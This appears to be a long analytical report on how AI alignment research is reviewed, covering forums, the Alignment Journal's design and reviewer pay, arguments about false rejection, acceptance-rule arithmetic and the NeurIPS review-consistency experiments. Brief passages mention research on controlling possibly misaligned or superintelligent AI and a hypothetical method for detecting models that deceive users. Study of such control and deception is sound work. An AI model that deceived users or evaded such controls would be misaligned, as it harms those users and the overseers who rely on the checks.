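Critics of open publication in other fields also worry about popularity. Simply Statistics' *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn't ready* (2016) predicts that without journals, readers would follow whoever has the most followers on Twitter. It also describes a simplified experiment in which accuracy rose from 39% to 78% after people reviewed one another's solutions. That result supports reviewing work, but it doesn't show that review must happen before publication.

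Times Higher Education's *Yes, peer review sucks. But attention-economy hellscapes would be worse* argues that if researchers simply uploaded their papers to public archives, readers would struggle to find the good ones. It proposes letting readers publicly comment on and rate papers, which the Alignment Forum already allows. The forum's scores help readers choose among posts, but they also direct more readers to posts that are already popular. Because the forum shows authors' names, well-known researchers have an advantage that double-blind review is meant to reduce.

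### Who does the reviewing

No editor assigns reviewers to a forum post, so the most qualified people may never read it. *Pediatrics*, a medical journal, had the same problem when it invited readers to comment on its articles online in the late 1990s. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *The problems with calling comments post publication peer review* (2012), the person who launched the system recalls a memorable statistical correction from a grocery store clerk. An editor would hardly have chosen the clerk as a reviewer, so openness helped in that case. But the system's founder later decided that the journal had created an online letters page and should not have called it peer review.

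One reader of Dai's post said that two anonymous reviewers assigned by a journal had found important flaws in one of his own articles. The journal required each of them to write a couple of pages. He thought they might have ignored the article if he had posted it online.

Experts also have little reason to review in public. Shah said that he already gave authors private feedback, mostly on papers, and that publishing it would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to explain himself to people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. Another participant thought that this leaves the field with too little criticism. Careful feedback takes effort to give, and authors find it uncomfortable to hear from people who don't share their assumptions, so the forum can't count on its users to provide enough of it.

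Curating research also takes experts' time. Shah used to write a newsletter summarising alignment research, and a commenter said he had tried to revive it but soon stopped. The commenter thought part-time staff could do the job, but someone else replied that summarising papers well requires rare skills.

Some people think status could motivate more reviewers and authors. A regular LessWrong contributor told Dai that he found it very discouraging to post and get no response. He argued that academia attracts contributors partly because publications and citations bring status. Dai admitted that status motivated him too, but feared that a forum that rewarded academic success would copy academia's bad incentives.

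Another option is to pay people to write good reviews on the existing forums, as a commenter on Habryka's post proposed. Dai had warned against letting funders award grants based on online discussions, since he thought these discussions work partly because no money depends on them. His warning applies less to paying reviewers, as long as their pay doesn't depend on which side they take.

### What outsiders can learn from a forum post

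A specialist can learn more from a good forum discussion than from a conference's decision to accept a paper, because the specialist can read the objections and the author's replies. An official or a researcher from another field may not be able to follow the discussion. A post's score of 100 doesn't show whether anyone checked the work, and its promotion to the Alignment Forum shows only that a member or administrator thought it belonged there.

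The forum's connection to LessWrong may also put academics off. The interpretability researcher who had trouble getting a post onto the forum expected colleagues to react badly to having to post on a site about "rationality" and hope someone would promote their work.

Shimi's proposed tag would give outsiders a clearer signal. But someone would have to act as an editor, choosing the reviewers and deciding which posts had passed.

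## The case for a journal built for alignment

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay founded the Alignment Journal and announced it as a venue for conceptual and theoretical work that needs closer checking than a blog post gets. They intended it for work that machine learning conferences are unlikely to accept, for instance because it doesn't raise scores on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems).

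In a later post on the features of the Alignment Journal, the founders describe the shortcomings of the alternatives. Traditional journals cover the disciplines that alignment draws on, from mathematics to neuroscience, but they are slow, conservative and often unfamiliar with alignment research. Machine learning conferences are faster, but the founders think they favour short-term gains in AI capabilities over lasting understanding, and that their reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated. Workshops filter papers badly and do little for an author's career. On forums, experts examine a few popular posts closely and neglect most of the rest, partly because universities give them no credit for commenting.

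The founders haven't counted the good papers that these venues have served poorly, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap is only partial, since Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found peer-reviewed theory on agents that resist correction in their survey.

The founders chose a journal over another conference because authors could submit at any time and editors could recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines as well as from among the submitting authors. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of a conference in a neighbouring field, dropped its single annual deadline in October for a similar reason. Its editors found that when they had to assign every reviewer at once, they chose reviewers by availability and not necessarily by expertise. They expect rolling submissions to improve this but have no results yet.

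### The ILIAD and ODYSSEY trials

The founders had tested parts of their plan at ILIAD, a conference series for mathematical and conceptual alignment research. About 120 people attended the first conference in 2024, and the organisers afterwards reviewed and published some of the papers. Proceedings of ILIAD (2025) describes what went wrong. The organisers had asked each submitting author to review two randomly assigned papers, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The editors also found it hard to apply a consistent standard.

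The first issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months, longer than the conference cycle that critics of peer review already consider too slow. The organisers decided that it should take two months at most. They had worried most about getting too few submissions, but they received enough and thought the quality was good overall. The trial therefore showed some demand for such a venue, but also that a small, specialised venue can match papers to reviewers as badly as a large one.

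For the proceedings of the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer per paper could earn another $100 by writing a public summary. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper at $300 each, plus the summary, reviewing a paper cost about $850. If the $300 average reflects the editors' actual ratings, they judged at least half of the reviews excellent.

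The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference. The founders suspect they should have paid for the whole discussion, not only the first report, though they acknowledge that the conference deadline may also explain the prompt start. When they described these results, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme.

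### From submission to decision

Before submitting a paper to the Alignment Journal, a researcher must post it under her own name on arXiv or one of four other preprint archives. A senior editor usually recruits an action editor to handle the paper. If the editors don't desk-reject it, the Journal lists it on its homepage, where any researcher can volunteer to review it.

Dai valued forums because the readers most interested in a post can find it themselves. The Journal tries to keep that advantage but lets the action editor turn away volunteer reviewers who lack the expertise. The editor may also invite reviewers suggested by the author, though typically no more than one. *SciPost Physics*, a successful newer physics journal, already lists its submissions and invites any researcher to report on them. The drawback is that outsiders can work out which papers the Journal rejected, which may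 deter some authors.

The founders call their proposed process semi-confidential. Reviewers are anonymous to the author and discuss the paper in private, but they know who she is because her preprint already names her. They may ask her to clarify something before they write their first report, so that they don't spend hours criticising a claim she never made.

If the editors accept a paper, they normally publish the reviewers' names. If they reject it, the names stay secret, but the author may publish the discussion if she thinks the reviewers treated her unfairly. This gives her some protection against a careless rejection, although to use it she would have to reveal that her paper was rejected.

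These rules give reviewers a reason to be cautious, because a reviewer who recommends a paper that turns out to be wrong will usually have their name attached to it. The founders acknowledge that a reviewer could still wrongly reject a good paper and remain anonymous.

### Reviewer abstracts

The founders think it wasteful for experts to spend hours reviewing a paper when readers learn only that it was accepted. Each paper in the Journal will therefore be published with the author's abstract and a reviewer abstract, in which one of its reviewers summarizes its content, strengths and caveats. The Journal now calls these "review summaries".

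Under the ODYSSEY instructions, reviewers were to write 150 to 500 words and give no overall verdict. If part of a paper was weak, they had to describe the problem so that readers could judge it for themselves.

One of the ODYSSEY papers, by Aryeh Brill, concerns scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI models make fewer prediction errors as they get larger. Brill built a mathematical model in which a system divides a fixed capacity between circuits that each serve one task and general circuits that help with every task. The two abstracts describe the paper as follows:

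| | Author's abstract | Reviewer abstract, by Rif A. Saurous |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | General abilities appear abruptly once the model is large enough | The same, described as the most important and perhaps surprising finding |
| Method | Works out how a system with limited capacity would best use it | Adds that nothing in the model actually learns, and that it leaves out the training process and the supply of data |
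| Open problems | None mentioned | The paper doesn't explain why many general circuits suddenly appear, or which values of the model's parameters are realistic |

Someone who read only Brill's abstract might take the abrupt jump as a prediction about real AI systems. Saurous explains that the jump is a property of a simplified model whose connection to real systems is unknown. This explanation is more informative than an acceptance or a forum score, especially for a reader who couldn't follow the mathematics. But the founders picked this example to show how useful the abstracts can be, so it may be better than most.

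Authors don't have to endorse the reviewer abstract. If they object and can't persuade the reviewer or editor to change it, they can withdraw the paper, even after acceptance. The founders say that editors will work hard to find wording both sides can accept, and that the ODYSSEY abstracts caused very little conflict. But ODYSSEY authors had less at stake because they could still publish their papers elsewhere. The Alignment Journal is archival, so the reviewer abstract will stay attached to the permanent version of the paper.

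The threat of withdrawal could do harm even if no author withdraws a paper. An editor who wants to keep a paper may press reviewers to soften a caveat. Reviewers also expect the Journal to publish their names, and they may later need the author's goodwill. Thorstad criticised Open Philanthropy's paid reviews for similar reasons.

### What reviewers would earn

The founders expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. They have proposed a starting formula, which they intend to adjust:

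pay = *m* × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for the reviewer abstract

Here *m* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one. Appendices don't count as pages, and "early" means before a four-week deadline. The founders work out two cases for a 20-page paper:

| | Ordinary review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
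| Doubling for excellence | none | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | none | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

If a review takes 10 to 15 hours, as the mathematician quoted earlier estimated, the ordinary reviewer earns $40 to $60 an hour. For papers of more than 15 pages, an excellent rating is worth more than the largest speed bonus, so reviewers shouldn't be tempted to rush. But the formula makes their pay depend heavily on the editor's opinion of their work.

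The founders consider it reasonable to spend an average of about $3,000 per paper, roughly three and a half times what ODYSSEY spent. They say a typical American research paper costs far more than that to produce, between $50,000 and $200,000. Because pay rises with length, editors on a tight budget may prefer short papers. The founders don't mind, since long papers take more of the reviewers' time.

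The founders take more seriously the risk that payment will displace goodwill. Their examples include the Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. Similarly, a researcher who reviews out of duty may start to ask whether $600 is worth a weekend. Some good reviewers can't take the money, including most staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and some foreign students. The Journal plans to let them direct it to a charity, but the founders admit this is a much weaker incentive.

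Their general reply is that payment is an experiment, which they will change or abandon if it does harm. They have promised to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction. Those figures will show whether the scheme is failing badly, but a small journal will struggle to detect subtler effects. The Alignment Journal acknowledges, when discussing its AI tools, that it has too few users for much statistical power.

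### The board and the rules for acceptance

In September 2026 the Alignment Journal announced its board and rules. Eight senior editors control all scholarly decisions, while Riedel and MacKinlay run operations as managing editors. The senior editors are Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind, the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe, Jan Kulveit, Seth Lazar, Daniel Murfet, Tim Rudner, and Vanessa Kosoy, who seeks mathematical guarantees for safe agents. Seven advisers, including Paul Christiano and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, comment on strategy but don't normally handle papers.

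The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also contributed money, and NTT Research, where Riedel works, provides in-kind support.

The editors judge papers on correctness, insight and value. A correct paper has sound proofs, methods and arguments, and states serious caveats prominently. An insightful paper improves the principled understanding of intelligent systems. It needn't be strictly new, so a good synthesis of earlier work can qualify. To count as valuable, a paper should be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. The editors also want negative results, such as impossibility theorems and refutations of published claims.

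The last criterion resembles Dai's view that a paper needs only a few readers who see its worth. But the word "now" could count against work whose use becomes clear years later, and such work is especially vulnerable to premature rejection.

Editors will commonly desk-reject:

- interpretability papers that report what researchers found in a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish
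- tests of what AI systems can do or tend to do, without a theoretical or conceptual advance
- benchmarks and datasets
- training techniques that lack a principled basis and rely mainly on performance figures
- work on attacks and defences that ignores theory
- research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis.

The Journal began with invited submissions and planned to open to everyone in October. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on 22 October that submissions were open. This was about six months after April, the earliest date Riedel had once given for the first submissions.

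On the day of the announcement, the homepage of the Alignment Journal listed four papers under review and none published. One proves conditions under which a panel of possibly misaligned AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions. The second examines when optimising an imperfect version of human values leads to catastrophe. The third extends a theorem that capable agents must contain a model of their surroundings, and the fourth reviews the limitations of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. The editors had filled three of the nine reviewer places for these papers. The Journal had only just opened, so the unfilled places don't indicate a problem, but nobody yet knows whether it can find suitable reviewers quickly. Riedel hopes eventually to publish papers about a month after submission.

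### What the scope leaves out

The team with the paper on detecting deception would probably have trouble meeting the Journal's requirement that a claim still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The paper doesn't meet it if it only measures how well a method works on one language model. The team could add a proof of what the method can and can't detect, or argue that the paper belongs to another category the Journal welcomes, rigorous experiments on misalignment in the most advanced AI systems. The action editor would have to decide whether it belongs there.

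The founders answer that experimental papers can be published elsewhere. When they planned the ODYSSEY issue, they said that good journals already accepted almost all interpretability work and that they wanted to concentrate on papers nobody else could review better than they could. Riedel adds that the Journal can review a field well only if it has a good editor in that field. Both points justify a narrow journal, but they fit less well with the founders' complaint that alignment lacks one main venue, because researchers will still have to look elsewhere for most of the field's experiments.

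Speculative philosophy is a harder case, since conferences don't serve it well either. When asked whether the Journal would publish it, Riedel replied that a new technical journal takes a risk by also publishing in fields with less objective standards, because even a slight reputation for softness could hurt it. But he also said there would be no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that matters, and he asked for examples of philosophy papers it should accept.

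The September rules admit moral philosophy and conceptual arguments, provided that an argument is "precise enough to be wrong". That is a sensible standard for finished work, but it excludes ideas that researchers can't yet state precisely, which still depend on forum readers for feedback. Collman had the same worry about formal review on the Alignment Forum.

### Editors, authors and employers

The Journal can't avoid the conflicts of interest that come with a small field. Scott Aaronson, one of the advisers, co-wrote an ODYSSEY paper that the founders use to illustrate reviewer abstracts. Several members of the two boards work for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Van Roy leads a team at Google DeepMind, where the advisers Marcus Hutter and Victoria Krakovna also work, and Tsimerman is on OpenAI's safety team.

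Paying reviewers adds another conflict of interest, because editors might favour their friends. The founders worry that outsiders could see the scheme as another way for researchers to pocket charitable money.

The Journal's full board hears appeals, and an adviser can act as an ombudsman for complaints against editors. The founders also want to find reviewers outside the authors' usual networks, partly with AI tools. But an author can't complain about a conflict of interest she doesn't know about, and she won't know who is reviewing her paper. The Journal therefore needs clear rules about when editors and reviewers must step aside. In their post on its planned features, the founders listed the conflict-of-interest policy among the matters they had yet to settle.

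Riedel is wary of accepting money from AI companies because he thinks the bias it would create, both real and perceived, would outweigh the benefit. He would consider personal donations from their employees.

He also accepts that researchers may report only the results that suit them. One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they run an experiment. Riedel thinks a single journal can't impose it, because authors would publish elsewhere, and that it is too cumbersome for exploratory research. He expects the Journal's theoretical papers to suffer less from selective reporting than experimental psychology does. That is plausible for proofs, but it doesn't apply to the experiments the Journal has said it wants.

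### Evaluation without acceptance

The Unjournal, which works mainly in economics and social science, pays experts to evaluate research and publishes their evaluations. It doesn't accept or reject papers. An evaluator can still misjudge a sound paper, but the paper stays available and readers can compare it with the criticism. At the Alignment Journal, readers of a rejected paper see the reviewers' reasons only if the author or a reviewer chooses to publish them. The two projects are in contact, and David Reinstein of The Unjournal co-wrote the post that opened the Journal to submissions.

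Dropping the accept-or-reject decision doesn't solve the problem of finding experts in time. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord posted an influential argument that reinforcement learning was becoming a very inefficient way to improve language models. He inferred this partly from charts with no numbers on their axes. Six months later, The Unjournal was still deciding whether to evaluate the argument and knew of no independent check of Ord's chain of calculations, according to its *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026).

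The team's answers appear in The Unjournal's *Response Synthesis* (2026). One member thought the moment had passed, while another saw a chance to be first. Several suggested ways to work faster:

- publish as soon as one evaluation arrives
- book experts' time before choosing a paper
- pay an expert for one hour on the claim that matters most.

The Alignment Journal could try the last two without changing its standards. Publishing after a single evaluation is riskier, because no second expert would correct the first one's mistakes.

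Most of those who answered didn't want The Unjournal to move into technical AI safety. Lorenzo Pacchiardi thought it would struggle to find a useful role alongside the Alignment Journal and the conferences. But the Alignment Journal turns away most tests of particular models, and conferences may take more than half a year to present them. David Manheim strongly opposed competing on technical safety but suggested that The Unjournal review model cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and its safety tests. Companies publish these cards without outside peer review, and the Alignment Journal doesn't cover them.

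## The case for accepting more bad work to lose less good work

The Alignment Journal's founders hope to accept less bad work and reject less good work by finding better reviewers. Other critics of peer review would instead accept more papers, because they think rejecting a good paper usually harms research more than accepting a bad one.

### Gillies's argument against research assessment

Donald Gillies, a philosopher of science at University College London, makes the fullest argument of this kind. He attacked the UK's Research Assessment Exercise, in which panels of academics rated published research and universities gained or lost money based on the ratings. By 2008 more than £1.5 billion a year depended on it, according to Times Higher Education's *Call to scrap peer review in hunt for brilliant ideas*.

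Gillies (2006), in *Why Research Assessment Exercises Are a Bad Thing*, distinguishes two errors. A funder makes a Type I error (false rejection) when it withdraws money from research that would have produced excellent results, and a Type II error (false acceptance) when it keeps funding research that never produces any. He says the Research Assessment Exercise was designed only to prevent Type II errors, without considering the harm done by Type I errors.

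Gillies imagines four research programmes that tackle the same problem in different ways. Only the third will succeed, but nobody can know this beforehand. Few researchers work on it, so a committee chosen at random from the field will consist mostly of people from the other three and may well recommend cancelling it. If each programme costs £1 million, cancelling the third saves £1 million but wastes the £3 million spent on the others. If the funder keeps all four and adds a fifth that fails, it spends £5 million but solves the problem. Gillies concludes that funders should give at least some money to every approach.

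A funder can afford to support five approaches but not five hundred. Gillies admits that most researchers who reject their field's basic assumptions are cranks, and his example doesn't show how many of them a funder can support before the cost exceeds the value of the solution.

He thinks reviewers are most likely to reject the most important advances, because these contradict assumptions that the reviewers share. In a later article for the Italian site ROARS, he says that researchers take twenty or thirty years to agree on a work's value, and that their final opinion may differ wildly from their first. His evidence is historical cases, such as the virologist Harald zur Hausen's unpopular but correct theory about the cause of cervical cancer. Such cases prove that false rejections can do great harm, but they don't prove that false rejections are common.

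A commenter who had taken part in two rounds of the British exercise replied that only 1% to 5% of research is hard to judge. They said most of the rest fails basic tests of coherence, rigour or clarity, which revolutionary work usually passes. They agreed with Gillies that panels shouldn't try to separate very good research from the very best. This suggests that reviewers could compromise by rejecting only work that fails the basic tests. *Arbitrariness of peer review* (2015), an analysis of a reviewing experiment at NeurIPS, similarly suggested accepting about 56% of submissions, whereas ICLR accepted 27.4% for 2026.

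Reviewers may also have a personal reason to err toward rejection, even when their names aren't published. *The Miracle of Peer Review and Development in Science* (2016), which simulates authors and reviewers, points out that rejection is safer for the reviewer because a rejected paper's quality may never come to light. The simulation assumes this incentive, so it doesn't show how strongly real reviewers respond to it.

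### Whether only the best work matters

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni makes a related argument on his blog, Experimental History. He calls food safety a weak-link problem because it depends on how bad the worst food is. Music is a strong-link problem, since people listen to what they like and ignore the rest. He considers science a strong-link problem too, because good theories last and bad ones eventually disappear. By his figures, peer review takes about 15,000 years of researchers' time every year, and he thinks it mainly discourages novel and risky work.

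*A model of strong link science and peer review* tries to make this argument more precise. It assumes that a few excellent projects produce most of science's benefits, and concludes that removing the worst half of projects would barely raise the average benefit. But that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the best five of 100 projects produce 90% of the benefits. If a funder replaces the worst 50 with 50 that are as good as those it kept, the average benefit rises by at least 80%. Filtering helps little only if it also removes many of the best projects, or if no better projects are available to replace the worst ones.

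One of Mastroianni's readers objected that people also use research to make everyday decisions, for which its average quality matters. A doctor friend of the reader's had complained that weak studies supported the use of some very common drugs. Asimov Press' *A Defense of Peer Review* accepts that plenty of junk gets into leading journals, but argues for strengthening peer review in response.

### The argument applied to alignment

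Nobody seems to have applied Gillies's argument to alignment in similar detail. The closest attempt is *Language is not a compression algorithm for anxiety*, a LessWrong post by someone whose earlier submission the moderators had rejected. In the author's paraphrase, the moderators said that speculative theories take too long to evaluate and that most similar submissions had been wrong.

The author considers it reasonable to reject some good work in order to keep out bad work, but thinks this is especially dangerous in alignment. Missing an important idea could threaten humanity's survival, while following a few dead ends would waste relatively little. A few sites also dominate the discussion, so their moderators' mistakes affect much of the field. The author suggests creating a place for unfinished ideas, labelling posts by how confident their authors are, and replacing silent rejections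 with written rebuttals.

The weakness of this argument is that moderators may have to read hundreds of bad submissions, not just a few, to find one good one. The researchers who read them have less time for their own work, which might also have produced an important idea. If the stakes are very high, wasting those researchers' time is very harmful too.

In *Existential Risk, Creativity and Well-Adapted Science*, the philosopher Adrian Currie (2024) argues that research on existential risk, a broader field than AI safety, should put creativity ahead of productivity because it deals with unprecedented events. His argument supports giving unusual work more of a chance, but it leaves open how much bad work the field should accept in return.

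The Survival and Flourishing Fund already leans this way. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* (2021) describes a process for the 2022 grants that favours projects at least one adviser is excited to fund over projects that excite every adviser. The fund matters to alignment because 86% of its money went to AI in 2025 (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 2025).

### Polanyi's defence of scientific authority

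Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, had good reason to want looser standards for accepting scientific work, but in *The Potential Theory of Adsorption* (1963) he recounted the rejection of his own theory and defended the scientific authority that had rejected it. He had proposed the theory in the 1910s to explain adsorption, the process by which gas molecules collect on the surface of a solid. Leading scientists, including Albert Einstein and Fritz Haber, thought it conflicted with what they knew about the forces between atoms, and most chemists preferred a rival theory by Irving Langmuir. Chemists took decades to accept Polanyi's theory.

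Polanyi didn't think scientists could have avoided the mistake. To work together, they need a shared view of how the world works. They also have to presume that evidence against this view is wrong, even when they can't explain it, because most such evidence will turn out to be false or irrelevant. He admitted that the authority of this shared view always threatens scientific progress but thought science couldn't do without it.

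A year earlier, Polanyi had given the general argument in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He wrote that "cranks, frauds and bunglers" would swamp the journals unless reviewers rejected papers whose conclusions seemed implausible. Some original work would suffer, but he thought scientists had to take that risk. He expected them to limit the damage by also rewarding originality, which encourages people to challenge accepted views.

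Polanyi's example is a set of experiments that Lord Rayleigh published in 1947. They seemed to show that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire could give it up to a hundred electron volts of energy, which would have been revolutionary. Physicists couldn't find anything wrong with the experiments, but they didn't believe the results or try to reproduce them, and Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by ignoring them.

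He doesn't compare the time scientists save by ignoring people like Rayleigh with what they lose by ignoring people like Polanyi. So he gives a good reason to have some filter, but no good reason to think scientists have set it to the right strictness.

Rayleigh and Polanyi also both published their work. Other scientists ignored it, but anyone interested could read it later. Their stories therefore give little support to a filter that prevents publication, and even less to one that stops research by cutting its funding. The danger of swamping journals has also changed, because online archives have plenty of space, although readers still have limited time.

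Polanyi's argument may also fit alignment less well than chemistry. He trusted scientific opinion because each scientist can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements connect the whole of science. Alignment has fewer established results for reviewers to rely on. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people have a much weaker record of agreeing and making clear progress on conceptual questions than in mathematics or the experimental sciences. Alignment reviewers who reject a conceptual paper as implausible may therefore be relying on little more than guesses. But the lack of good tests would also make it harder to get rid of bad ideas that looser review had let in.

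### Majority and champion rules compared

An example with invented numbers shows how much more good work a looser acceptance rule might save and how much more bad work it might let in. Suppose three reviewers independently assess each paper, and each has a 30% chance of backing a valid but unconventional paper and a 10% chance of backing a worthless one.

Under a majority rule, a venue accepts a paper if at least two reviewers back it. Under a champion rule, one strong supporter is enough. If *q* is the chance that a reviewer backs a paper, its chance of acceptance is:

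- majority rule: 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³
- champion rule: 1 − (1 − *q*)³

If the venue receives 1,000 papers, of which 50 are valid, it can expect these results:

| | Majority rule | Champion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting a valid paper | 21.6% | 65.7% |
| Chance of accepting a worthless paper | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| Valid papers accepted | about 11 | about 33 |
| Worthless papers accepted | about 27 | about 257 |

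The champion rule triples the number of valid papers accepted, but it also increases the number of worthless ones almost tenfold. It adds about 22 valid papers and 231 worthless ones, so the venue should prefer it only if rejecting a valid paper does more than about 10.5 times as much harm as accepting a worthless one.

The example assumes that reviewers judge independently. If all three always agreed, both rules would accept 30% of valid papers and 10% of worthless ones, and the champion rule would have no advantage. That rule therefore helps most when the reviewers have different backgrounds.

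The champion rule is also easier to cheat, which is a serious drawback in a field as small as alignment. If someone submits a worthless paper and arranges for a friend to review it, the champion rule guarantees acceptance. Under the majority rule, at least one of the other two reviewers must also back the paper, which happens 19% of the time.

### When a looser filter is worth it

Which rule is better depends heavily on the share of submissions that are valid. If 1% are valid, the champion rule is better only if rejecting a valid paper does more than about 55 times as much harm as accepting a worthless one. If half are valid, the champion rule accepts about 329 valid and 136 worthless papers, compared with 108 and 14 under the majority rule. It is then better as long as rejecting a valid paper does more than about 0.55 times as much harm as accepting a worthless one.

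*The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) suggests that some conferences are close to this second case. Its author, who has reviewed for and chaired leading computer systems conferences, estimates that in a typical batch of 15 papers, reviewers accept about three and reject another four to six that are also sound and original. This one person's impression of a different field implies that about half the submissions deserve acceptance. A forum that lets anyone post probably receives a much smaller share of good work, so its moderators have more reason to be strict.

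Bad papers also waste readers' time. If 50 of 1,000 papers are valid, a reader who picks accepted papers at random has to read about nine to find a valid one under the champion rule, but between three and four under the majority rule. MacKinlay and Riedel see saving this time as the point of peer review, which *An alignment journal coming soon* describes as using scarce researcher time to sort new ideas. Readers would lose less time if reviewers published their criticisms alongside the papers, as the Alignment Journal plans to do with its reviewer abstracts.

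A false rejection does less harm if people can still read the paper elsewhere, for instance on arXiv or LessWrong. *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* goes further and proposes treating papers as published before anyone reviews them. It argues that none of the supposed benefits of reviewing papers before publication has clear empirical support. Gillies's argument is stronger for funders than for journals when the researcher can't get the money elsewhere, because losing the grant may then stop the work altogether.

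The champion rule is most dangerous when people act on the results. A new idea about how to align AI can be treated as a strong-link problem, because researchers can develop the promising ideas and drop the others. A claim that a particular system is safe is more like a weak-link problem such as food safety. Marginal Revolution's *Strong and Weak Link Problems and the Value of Peer Review* (2023) also counts computer security as a weak-link problem, and an attacker needs only one flaw in a system's defences.

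Suppose one reviewer champions the paper on detecting deception while the other two doubt that its method works. If the doubters are right, publishing the paper may waste a few months of other researchers' time, but a company that relies on the method to decide that a model is safe may release one that deceives its users. The conference could reasonably accept the paper on one reviewer's recommendation, but the company should wait until independent teams have tested the method on its model.

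## How reliable reviewers' decisions are

The champion rule is worth considering only if reviewers often disagree about the same paper. NeurIPS has twice had two committees independently judge about a tenth of its submissions to measure how often the committees disagree.

### The NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated it with more papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the chairs chose papers at random, made a second copy of each, and split twice the usual number of reviewers between the copies. Each copy also had its own area chair and senior area chair. None of these people knew that a second committee was judging the same paper, but the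 submitting authors did, because they had to answer both sets of reviews.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Share with conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Conflicts expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

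The 23% disagreement rate and the replacement of about half the accepted papers describe the same result, though the second sounds worse. In 2021 each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. Because they accepted similar numbers, about half of the disagreements, or 11.5% of all papers, were papers that only the first committee accepted. The second committee therefore rejected about 51% of the first committee's choices (11.5 divided by 22.7).

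Random decisions would have been considerably less consistent. If each committee had accepted 22.7% of the papers by lottery, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of papers, and each would have rejected 77% of the other's choices. The real committees had about a third fewer disagreements. One committee's decision helps to predict another's, though not very well. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that it rejected.

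The two experiments gave similar results even though submissions had grown more than fivefold, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that decisions had become noisier. But the first experiment was too small to rule out a moderate change. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would also have accepted somewhere between 38% and just over 60% of the papers accepted in 2014.

Authors' replies to reviewers may have distorted the 2021 result by making the two committees disagree more. Some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers who already liked their paper, and for 50 papers they replied only on the copy with the higher average score.

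### What the committees disagreed about

Many of the conflicting decisions were on papers close to the borderline. Area chairs could mark a recommendation as borderline, meaning that the conference might move it up or down a level. The disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16% if a borderline acceptance counts as agreeing with a rejection, and a borderline rejection as agreeing with an acceptance.

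The 2021 chairs later showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. They received answers about 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% the respondent stood by the original decision, and in only 7% the respondent thought the other committee was right. On another 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite conclusions.

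Sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The conference accepted any paper that either committee recommended, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. It rejected only four disputed papers for that reason, and the committees disagreed about whether two others had fatal flaws. Most conflicts were therefore about how much a paper was worth or how serious its limitations were.

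Beygelzimer and colleagues also used the area chairs' borderline marks to estimate the effect of a stricter or looser standard. The last column shows what would happen if committees accepted the same share of papers by lottery.

| Papers accepted | Share of submissions | Rejected by the other committee | Rejected under a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those recommended for talks or special mention | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
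| All but the borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| The actual recommendations | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Borderline rejections as well | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

A conference that accepted fewer papers would make choices closer to a lottery. The two committees together recommended 51 papers for talks or special mention, and agreed on only three. If a conference accepted more papers, a second committee would reject a smaller share of those the first accepted, but mainly because the two would be more likely to agree by chance. The improvement over a lottery would stay at about 35%.

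### Scores and later citations

To explain the inconsistency, Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. They estimated the variance of each part, which measures how much it makes scores differ:

- shared judgement of quality: 1.28
- general strictness: 0.24
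- personal opinion: 1.27

After correcting for how strict each reviewer was, Cortes and Lawrence classed about half of the variation in scores as subjective. That half includes differences in expertise as well as taste. If only one reviewer knows enough to find a flaw, the model treats that reviewer's low score as personal opinion.

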